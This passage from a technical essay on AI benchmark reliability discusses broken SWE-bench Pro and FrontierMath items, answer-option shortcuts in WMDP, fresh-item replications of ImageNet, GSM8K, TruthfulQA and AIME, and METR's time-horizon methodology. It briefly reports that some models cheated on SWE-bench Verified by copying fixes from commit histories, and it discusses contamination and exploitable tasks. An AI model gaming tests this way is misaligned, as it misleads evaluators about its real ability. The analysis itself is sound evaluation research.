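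Some of these passes came from tests that check too little and so accept incomplete fixes. This was the main fault in about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second. That still leaves at least 26 passes by the first count and 36 by the second on tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. The models may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have been too severe. Memory probably isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI had found in February that models recalled much less of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

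*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Excluding tasks with overly lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts are 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath originally had 350 very hard mathematics problems, which Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. A program checks each answer. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes some of the faults found in January 2026. On one problem, the program had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The statement of a public sample problem contained an error, and several models had correctly solved the problem as written.

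In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The review covered the whole test, so the 42% is a rate for the full set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, though reviewers may have missed some errors. Earlier human checks had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied.

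Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, GPT-5.2 scored 17% before the correction (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*) and 32% after it (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.2*). On the private problems, it went from about 8 of 48 to 13 of 41. Removing seven unsolved problems would have raised the score only to 20%. If the two runs used the same settings, the rest of the gain came from corrected problems or from luck.

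Digital Applied reports a larger jump for GPT-5.5, from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of it to the corrections. That would require GPT-5.5 to pass 12 or 13 more problems, but Epoch AI corrected only 12 in Tier 4. GPT-5.5 would have had to switch from failing to passing on all 12, so part of the jump probably has another cause.

Even when the answer key is right, a correct answer may show less ability than the problem's author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a case in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before. The model seems to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

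### Answering without reading the question

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to their answers. For instance, their writers may make the right option longer or more precise than the wrong ones, and a language model can pick up such patterns without understanding the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) investigates whether filtering training data can keep a model ignorant of dangerous biology. The researchers needed to know whether a filtered model's correct answers came from knowledge that had survived the filter or from patterns in the answer options. They removed biology questions that models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 of 1,273. Models scored substantially lower on the remaining questions than on the removed ones.

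Shortcuts can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model has no biology knowledge but exploits every shortcut. It answers all 405 removed questions correctly and gets a quarter of the other 868 right by guessing, for a score of 49% instead of the 25% expected from guessing alone. Shortcuts also make the filter look less effective. If an unfiltered model answers 70% of the 868 questions correctly and also exploits every shortcut, it scores 80% on the full test. The gap between the two models is then 31 points on the full test, compared with 45 on the 868 harder questions.

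Removing every question a model can answer from the options alone may also remove some that measure real knowledge, because a model that knows some biology may rule out wrong options without seeing the question itself.

### Finding suspect items from the results

Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so evaluators use the results to decide which items to check first. For each item, they compute the correlation between passing it and the score on the rest of the test, across many models. This correlation is normally positive. If it is negative, stronger models tend to fail the item more often than weaker ones, which often means that the answer key is wrong. Strong models are then marked wrong for giving the right answer, while some weak models happen to choose the wrong answer listed in the key. A correlation near zero may mean that models are guessing, or that success depends on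 having seen the solution.

If every model fails an item, there is no correlation to compute. The evaluator can instead check whether several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. For multiple-choice items, she can also hide the question and see whether models still choose the right option.

All these checks produce false alarms. With results from 20 models, an item whose true correlation is 0.3 will show a negative one about a tenth of the time. On a test of 500 such items, that would wrongly flag about 50 sound items. A single model that can't see the question will still guess the right answer to a quarter of four-option items, so the evaluator needs several models or repeated trials. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI's engineers did not confirm 37 of the 286 flagged tasks as broken, and the agent-assisted review did not confirm 86, so automatically deleting every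 flagged task would have removed these unconfirmed ones too.

An item can also have a negative correlation because it tests a specialised subject that a generally weaker model was trained on more heavily, or because a strong model refuses a question that a weaker one answers. Deleting such items makes the test more consistent but narrows what it covers. In a dangerous-capability test, the deleted items could be the only evidence that a mediocre model is exceptionally good at one dangerous skill.

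Deleting only items that models often fail also tends to raise scores. If a system passed 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones, removing the flawed tasks would raise its score from 80% to 88%. Any undeserved passes on the other tasks would still count.

It is safer to use the statistics to choose which items people should read, then repair faulty items where possible, as Epoch AI did with most of the faulty problems in FrontierMath. Evaluators should also check a random sample of the unflagged items. If they checked 50 of the 362 unaudited tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found two faulty, they could estimate that about 14 of the 362 are faulty. Adding the 82 already found would bring the faulty share to about 19% of the benchmark, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 26%.

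## What happened when tests were rebuilt with fresh items

Chance, tuning, contamination and faulty items can each make a system's score differ from its accuracy on new tasks. Researchers can measure their combined effect with a replication, in which they write new items using the original procedure and run the same systems on both sets.

### How a replication works

A researcher who replicates a test uses the original sources, gives the item writers the original instructions and applies the original filters. She checks that the old and new items are equally hard, then runs the same systems on both sets with the same prompts and scaffold. Because the two sets contain different items, she can't pair the results item by item, and the difference between the scores includes the full sampling error of both sets.

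Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap between the two scores into three parts. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ be a system's scores on the two sets, and let $\alpha_{\text{old}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ be its accuracy on the populations behind them. Then

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}} - \alpha_{\text{old}})}_{\text{tuning, contamination}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_{\text{old}} - \alpha_{\text{new}})}_{\text{harder items}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}$$

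The first part also includes the effect of chance in which items were drawn for the original test. Nobody can observe $\alpha_{\text{old}}$ or $\alpha_{\text{new}}$, so a single system's gap doesn't show how much each part contributed.

Chance is the easiest part of a score drop to bound, because an ordinary confidence interval covers it. To check difficulty, the researcher can have people attempt both the old and fresh items, or run models that are older than the original test. Nobody could have tuned or trained those models on the test, so they should score equally well on both sets if the items are equally hard. If tuning contributed to the drop, later models should tend to lose more on fresh items, because they have had more chances to adapt to the original test. To check for contamination, she can see whether the models with the strongest signs of having memorized the old items also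 lose the most.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Models sort tiny pictures into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and photographs into a thousand classes in ImageNet. Researchers had been competing on both for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the tests. They took new pictures from the original sources and repeated the labelling process, which gave 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then tested a broad range of published models.

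Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance can't explain these drops, because with 10,000 images a 95% interval extends at most one point on either side of the score.

Later, better models lost fewer points on the new tests, which is the opposite of what tuning to the original tests would predict. Each extra point on the original test went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could still have caused a loss that is the same for every model. The pattern also depends on measuring losses in points rather than as relative increases in error. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of an older model, VGG, roughly doubled, from 7.0% to 15.1%.

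The remaining explanation was the difficulty of the images. ImageNet's makers had shown candidate photographs to paid online workers and kept those that most workers agreed belonged to the class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, and images with a high selection frequency are easier for models too. Recht and colleagues made three new ImageNet sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images from each. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest selection frequencies, 3.2 points lower on a middle set, and 11.8 points lower on the set they had matched to the original. Choosing different correctly labelled images therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

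The matched set gave the largest drop, which was odd. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of that drop to regression to the mean. Recht and colleagues had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. If an original ImageNet photograph and a new candidate both have a measured frequency of 75%, the original's true frequency is probably higher, because it comes from a set already filtered for clear pictures. The candidate's is probably lower, because it comes from an unfiltered pool in which clear pictures are rarer. Matching images this way makes the new set harder, even though the measurement errors average zero.

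Engstrom and colleagues give a simple model of the size of this effect. If true frequencies follow a $\text{Beta}(a, b)$ distribution in the pool and $\text{Beta}(a+1, b)$ in ImageNet, and $n$ workers see each image, the matched set is a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+a+b}\,\text{ImageNet} + \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\,\text{unfiltered pool}$$

With $a = b = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the new set has the difficulty of the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share would be 9%.

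They then showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurements had made the new ones look slightly easier. Correcting for this difference reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points (plus or minus 1.0) to 3.6 (plus or minus 1.5). About two thirds of the ImageNet drop came from the way the replication matched the images, leaving very little for tuning to explain.

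Having people solve the items does not rule out this kind of error. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that average human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images, so the new ones may be harder only for models.

### GSM1k

Contamination is a sharper concern with GSM8K, the school mathematics test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write a matching set called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. Nobody used a language model. Other people solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from it. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The team then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

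The new problems in GSM1k were checked against those in GSM8K in three ways. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems are no harder, though a group this small could easily miss a modest difference. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak evidence because models that old solve very few problems of this kind, which leaves little room for a gap.

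The worst models lost 8 points on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models lost accuracy at nearly every size. With a little over 1,200 items in each set and scores near 80%, the standard error of the gap between a model's two scores is about 1.6 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain an 8-point drop, but it could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model.

Frontier models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed almost no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues think this is because a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. They consider this more likely than careful filtering of the training data, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no gap, and it would be strange for the company to have kept the test out of only that model's data. Even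 the models with large gaps had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

To test whether memorization explained the gaps, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test items. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but either way most of the variation is unexplained.) One of the models with the largest gaps, a version of Mistral trained for mathematics, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data included a few GSM8K items. So some gaps probably came from training on similar problems, or from choosing the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

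*Excess Separability* (2026) argues that scores alone can't distinguish the effects of memorised items from those of imperfect matching or habits fitted to GSM8K's style. It recommends first doing a simple check of the matching, by testing whether superficial features are enough to tell the old items from the new. If they do no better than chance, the two sets are well matched on those features, though they could still differ in some other way that affects a model. The paper then proposes looking for traces of exposure in the model's internal activations.

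### A retrospective holdout for TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular errors. Its makers published all of it, leaving no holdout, so Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote one for *Benchmark Inflation*. Their holdout covers only the misconception questions from the part of the test that had not been filtered using GPT-3. The filter removed questions that a particular version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and it could not be repeated because that version is no longer available.

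They required the new set to pass four tests of likeness, and rewrote items until it did:

- Models older than TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets. The three they tried differed by 1 to 3 points.
- A small language model, BERT, trained to tell old items from new, had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
- People who saw two old items and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.
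- The typical similarity in meaning between items, measured from their embeddings, had to be about the same in both sets. This result seems to have been the closest call, at 6.7% against a cut-off of 5%.

Some of the 20 newer models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. In an earlier recall test of the same three models, Mistral 7B had the highest success rate and GPT-3.5 the lowest, so the models that recalled more had smaller gaps. Three models are too few to draw a conclusion from this pattern.

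Haimes and colleagues' claim that their results conclusively show "evaluation gaming" seems too strong. Passing a similarity test means only that the test found no difference between the old and new questions, and a small test can miss a large difference. The margin of error on the difference in difficulty was 8 points for one of the older models. The smallest margin was 2.8 points, for GPT-NeoX-20B, a weak model. Exposure to the public questions is still the most likely cause of a gap of 11 or 13 points, but a few of those points could come from the new questions being harder. A gap also doesn't show that anybody cheated, since exposure can be accidental.

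A rebuilt test also stays fresh for only a limited time. Parts of the new TruthfulQA set have been on the web since January 2024, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025.

### New contests and tasks dated after training

Mathematics competitions supply fresh items because their organisers write new problems every year, so nobody has to imitate an old test. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on contests soon after they took place and compared the results with the previous year's. They used human entrants' scores to estimate the change in difficulty. If entrants at a given percentile score ten points lower in 2025 than in 2024, a model at the same level should also score about ten points lower.

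On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than the human results would predict. QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and so probably rarer in training data.

The comparison between the two contests is good evidence of exposure to AIME 2024, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each AIME year has only 30 problems. If a model scores about 80% in both years and most of the variance lies between problems, the standard error of the gap is around 9 points. All the models attempted the same 60 problems, so finding a gap in many of them adds less evidence than it seems to. QwQ's 40-point gap still stands out because it is much larger than other models' gaps on the same problems.

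The team also found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem already online, though most of these problems were easy. Whether a contest is fresh also depends on the model. *Seirênes* (2026), a study of a training method, gives the example of AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5 was released but before the later Qwen3-2507 series was.

Contests have also become too easy for the best models. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the team that runs MathArena, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the six-problem 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The average score across MathArena's tests was 84%, up from 45% a year earlier. The team now retires tests that no longer separate models and adds harder ones, including questions drawn every month from new research papers. This keeps the items fresh, but the changing difficulty makes scores harder to compare from year to year.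 To put models on one scale, the team uses other models' results to estimate how a model would have scored on tests it never took.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) takes a similar approach to programming. An automated pipeline collects recent software problems, and every model attempts them with the same simple scaffold and prompts. If scores fall from one month's tasks to the next, the later tasks may be harder. To separate difficulty from exposure during training, evaluators need some models whose training ended before both months, as in the checks with older models above.

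Fully automatic generation is cheaper still. Liang, Yu and colleagues, in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, make a new private test every six months from recent research papers. The questions ask a model to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps, or choose the next passage. After one use, the team publishes the questions and marks them as expired. For each model they compute a "rugged score", which averages the relative difference between public and private results. For one matched pair of tests with scores $M_{\text{public}}$ and $M_{\text{private}}$, it is

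$$2 \times \frac{M_{\text{public}} - M_{\text{private}}}{M_{\text{public}} + M_{\text{private}}}$$

The two tests require different skills, so a model that scores 80% on ordinary mathematics problems and 30% on reordering sentences from mathematics papers gets 0.91 whether or not it has seen the public problems. The generated questions are at least consistent, since the scores of Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation below one point when the team generated the test 32 times from the same papers. But its scores were all between about 24% and 32%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so there was little ability for the test to measure.

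### Public and private code in SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks from public code with tasks from code that no model should have seen. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open projects, and the commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from start-ups.

The paper reports two sets of public scores, so the size of the drop on the commercial set depends on which is used. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks in the main results and 17.6% in runs with a cost limit of two dollars per task. It solved 9.1% of the commercial set, which is about 34 points below the first score and 8.5 below the second. The paper doesn't give the cost limit for the commercial runs, but they cover the same models as the limited public runs, so the smaller drop is probably the right one. Compared with the limited public runs, GPT-5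 at its high reasoning setting fell from 25.9% to 15.7% on the commercial set, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%.

GPT-5's gap is 10.2 points, with a margin of error of 5.3 points if the tasks are independent. But the tasks are grouped by project, and if results within a project are as correlated as Qiu found on SWE-bench Verified (about 0.035), the margin grows to nearly 8 points. It may be even larger, because success rates on SWE-bench Pro range from under 10% to over 50% across projects for some models. The gap for Opus 4.1 is within the margin of error even if the tasks are independent.

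Even if the gap is real, it could have several causes. Models may remember the public projects, or start-up code may be harder to work with, as Deng and colleagues think is more likely. The public and commercial tasks may also differ in how many faults they have; OpenAI's audit later found many in the public ones. The amount of detail in the instructions matters even more than where the code comes from. When Deng and colleagues removed the detailed requirements from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

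A third set, with 858 tasks from 12 other open projects, would make a much better replication. It mirrors the public set, and the team has kept it private to check for overfitting later. Both sets consist of the same kind of code, so a gap between public and private scores would be easier to attribute to exposure or tuning.

### The gaps side by side

Scores and gaps are in percentage points, and some rows give only the gap. The margins of error for the single models and for GSM1k are calculated from the number of items, assuming the items are independent.

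| Test | Systems | Original score | Fresh score | Gap | 95% margin | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | ±0.9 | Harder images |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | ±1.6 | Harder images |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | ±0.9 | Mostly harder images |
| ImageNet, difficulty corrected | Average | – | – | 3.6 | ±1.5 | Unknown |
| GSM8K and GSM1k | Worst models | – | – | 8 | about ±3 | Exposure, similar training data |
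| GSM8K and GSM1k | Frontier models of 2024 | – | – | about 0 | about ±3 | No clear gap |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | GPT-4 | – | – | 11.1 | – | Exposure, perhaps difficulty |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Many models | – | – | 10–20, adjusted for difficulty | – | Exposure, chance |
| SWE-bench Pro, public and commercial | GPT-5 (high) | 25.9 | 15.7 | 10.2 | ±5.3 | Different code, perhaps exposure |
| SWE-bench Pro, public and commercial | Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 4.9 | ±5.4 | Could be chance |

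The gaps in the last few columns range from zero to more than 10 points, so subtracting a typical value from new scores would be a mistake. The two largest causes, harder items and exposure, also call for different responses. If a model has seen the old items, its old score overstates what it can do, but if the new items are harder, both scores may be correct, each for its own population of items.

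### Rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind the study of training on the test task, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He says they drove progress anyway, partly because models' rankings replicate better than their scores.

The image tests support him strongly. Of the 15 models that Recht and colleagues list in their main results, none moved more than three places, although every score fell. They offer a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose each system has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the items follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Accuracy is then

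$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Harder items raise $\mu$ for every system, so all scores fall and the order stays the same. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\mu$ rises by 0.5, a system at 95% falls to 90%, one at 80% to 69%, and one at 50% to 36%.

The model gives each system a single skill level that applies equally to old and new items. That assumption fails when some systems have had more exposure to the old items than others. On GSM8K, a system that loses 8 points on fresh problems will fall below any system that trailed it by less than 8 and loses none. On SWE-bench Pro, six systems ran on the public code under the same limit and also attempted the commercial code. Three of the 15 pairs changed order between the two sets, including the top two systems, and the rank correlation was 0.77. Most of those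 reversals could be due to chance, since the systems' scores were close.

Correlations also look better when the systems differ widely in ability. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83%, so even an imprecise test could rank them. MathArena finds rank correlations above 0.8 between different contests, but its results don't identify the best of its top four models with 95% confidence. Hardt's own work on training on the test task shows that unequal practice can also create a lead. His claim holds up well for broad comparisons between systems with similar preparation, but less well when systems are close in ability or their preparation differs.

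Stable rankings don't help when a decision depends on an absolute score. Suppose a regulator had required a safeguard for any system that scored at least 75% on ImageNet. On the original test, at least 30 of the models would have needed the safeguard. On the matched replication, none would have, because the best model scored 72.2%, even though the models ranked in nearly the same order. On the set with the most easily recognised images, more models would have needed it than on the original test.

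A regulator who switches to a new test could adjust the threshold to match. Recht and colleagues fitted a line on which 75% on the original ImageNet corresponds to about 63% on the new one. Fitting such a line requires many reference systems that have taken both tests, and a system that has seen the original items may fall far from it. The line also doesn't show whether 75% was the right threshold on the original test.

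## How METR's time-horizon estimates changed with the task suite

The replications so far compared percentages, but METR reports a time horizon. This is the length of task it predicts a model will complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and usually quotes the 50% horizon. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the horizon for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

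### How human times become a horizon

A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster. To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. If nobody succeeds, or METR has no human attempts, a researcher normally estimates the length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire and probably less for someone who knows the code.

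The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

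$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% horizon, the bracketed term is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 720 minutes (12 hours), and METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore $720 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6}$, or about 71 minutes. With a slope of 1, it would be 180 minutes. Both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve gets flatter and its 80% horizon can fall.

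The formula also gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't report horizons at this level. In a January 2026 note published by METR, one of the original paper's main authors says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that passed all 300 could still have a failure rate as high as 1%, by a one-sided 95% bound. And if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, so every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

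A model with a 50% success rate can do much better on some tasks than on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap

METR's tasks come from about 80 families with between one and 20 tasks each. When it fits the curve, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

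METR computes a confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each drawn family and the attempts at each drawn task in the same way. It fits the curve to the resampled results and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

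METR resamples whole task families, so its interval corresponds to one for generalised accuracy. The interval often runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. It doesn't account for errors in the human completion times or a poor choice of curve.

### From 170 tasks to 228

For *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new tasks came from HCAST, METR's own collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks after the original paper. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to exploit. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

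The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
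| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals for the best models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times.

The new task suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones, which makes progress look faster. In the trend since 2023, the time it takes the best horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131. That is 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year, though METR calls it 20% more rapid. In the trend since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. In the trend since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not rerun the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates with both suites.

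METR says the new horizons generally lie within the old intervals, as they do in six of the seven rows above. This is weaker evidence of replication than it may seem, because 155 of the new suite's 228 tasks (68%) were already in the old suite, while the old intervals describe how the estimates might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. As a rough approximation, we can assume that each estimate is a simple average over independent tasks, that the model gets the same result on a shared task both times, and that the added tasks are no harder or easier than the rest. The new estimate would then fall inside the old 95% interval about 99.8% of the time, compared with about 86% if all 228 tasks were new. METR's revisions to the shared tasks make the real overlap somewhat smaller, but agreement was still very likely from the start.

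The exception in the table is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose time horizon fell to 3.6 minutes, below the old lower limit of 4.0. The new doubling time since 2023 is barely inside its old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it updated the pool without a rigid rule for selecting tasks. A stricter replication would fit horizons to the 73 added tasks alone and compare them with the old horizons.

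METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. To separate this effect from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse with Inspect, perhaps because Vivaria's scaffold suited them better. On the new tasks, the horizons were very similar with both programs for all three models that METR tried. The software probably explains only a small part of the changes in the table. It explains none of the fall for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria.

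### Removing the public tasks

METR tested how much its estimates depend on other choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). One concern was that models might have seen some of the tasks before, since about 15% are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR removed the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

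The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. The success rate rose from 0% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6 on a task about training a small chatbot, and from 25–50% to 86–100% on three other RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve making code or a model as fast or accurate as possible, and Opus 4.6 is good at such optimisation problems in general. METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

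This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. Because every RE-Bench task is public, removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of task. A model that had seen those tasks and a model that was simply good at optimisation would both score lower without them. New, private optimisation tasks of similar length would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### The shape of the curve

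A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Even a few failures on tasks with a predicted 99.9% chance of success would make the fit much worse, so the best fit is a flatter curve. For a strong model, whose results are mostly successes, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

A model's estimated 50% time horizon can fall even when its results improve. METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

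Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's program made this flattening worse. The program used regularisation, a common technique, to penalise steep slopes, but the penalty was strong enough to distort the results. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4), or 294 minutes. This is nearly the same as the old suite's 289 minutes, although that figure was also calculated with the penalty.

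METR also tried other ways of fitting the results. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, some used curves of a different shape, and some assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR used leave-one-family-out validation to see which curve predicted best. It removed one task family from a model's results, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the missing family. It repeated this for every family and every model. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the model's results on the rest of the family would have revealed much about its result on the missing task.

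A logistic curve with one slope for all models gave the best predictions, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, well below the published 12 hours. The validation is good evidence about new task families like those in the suite, but much weaker evidence about which curve is right for very long tasks, because the suite contains few of them.

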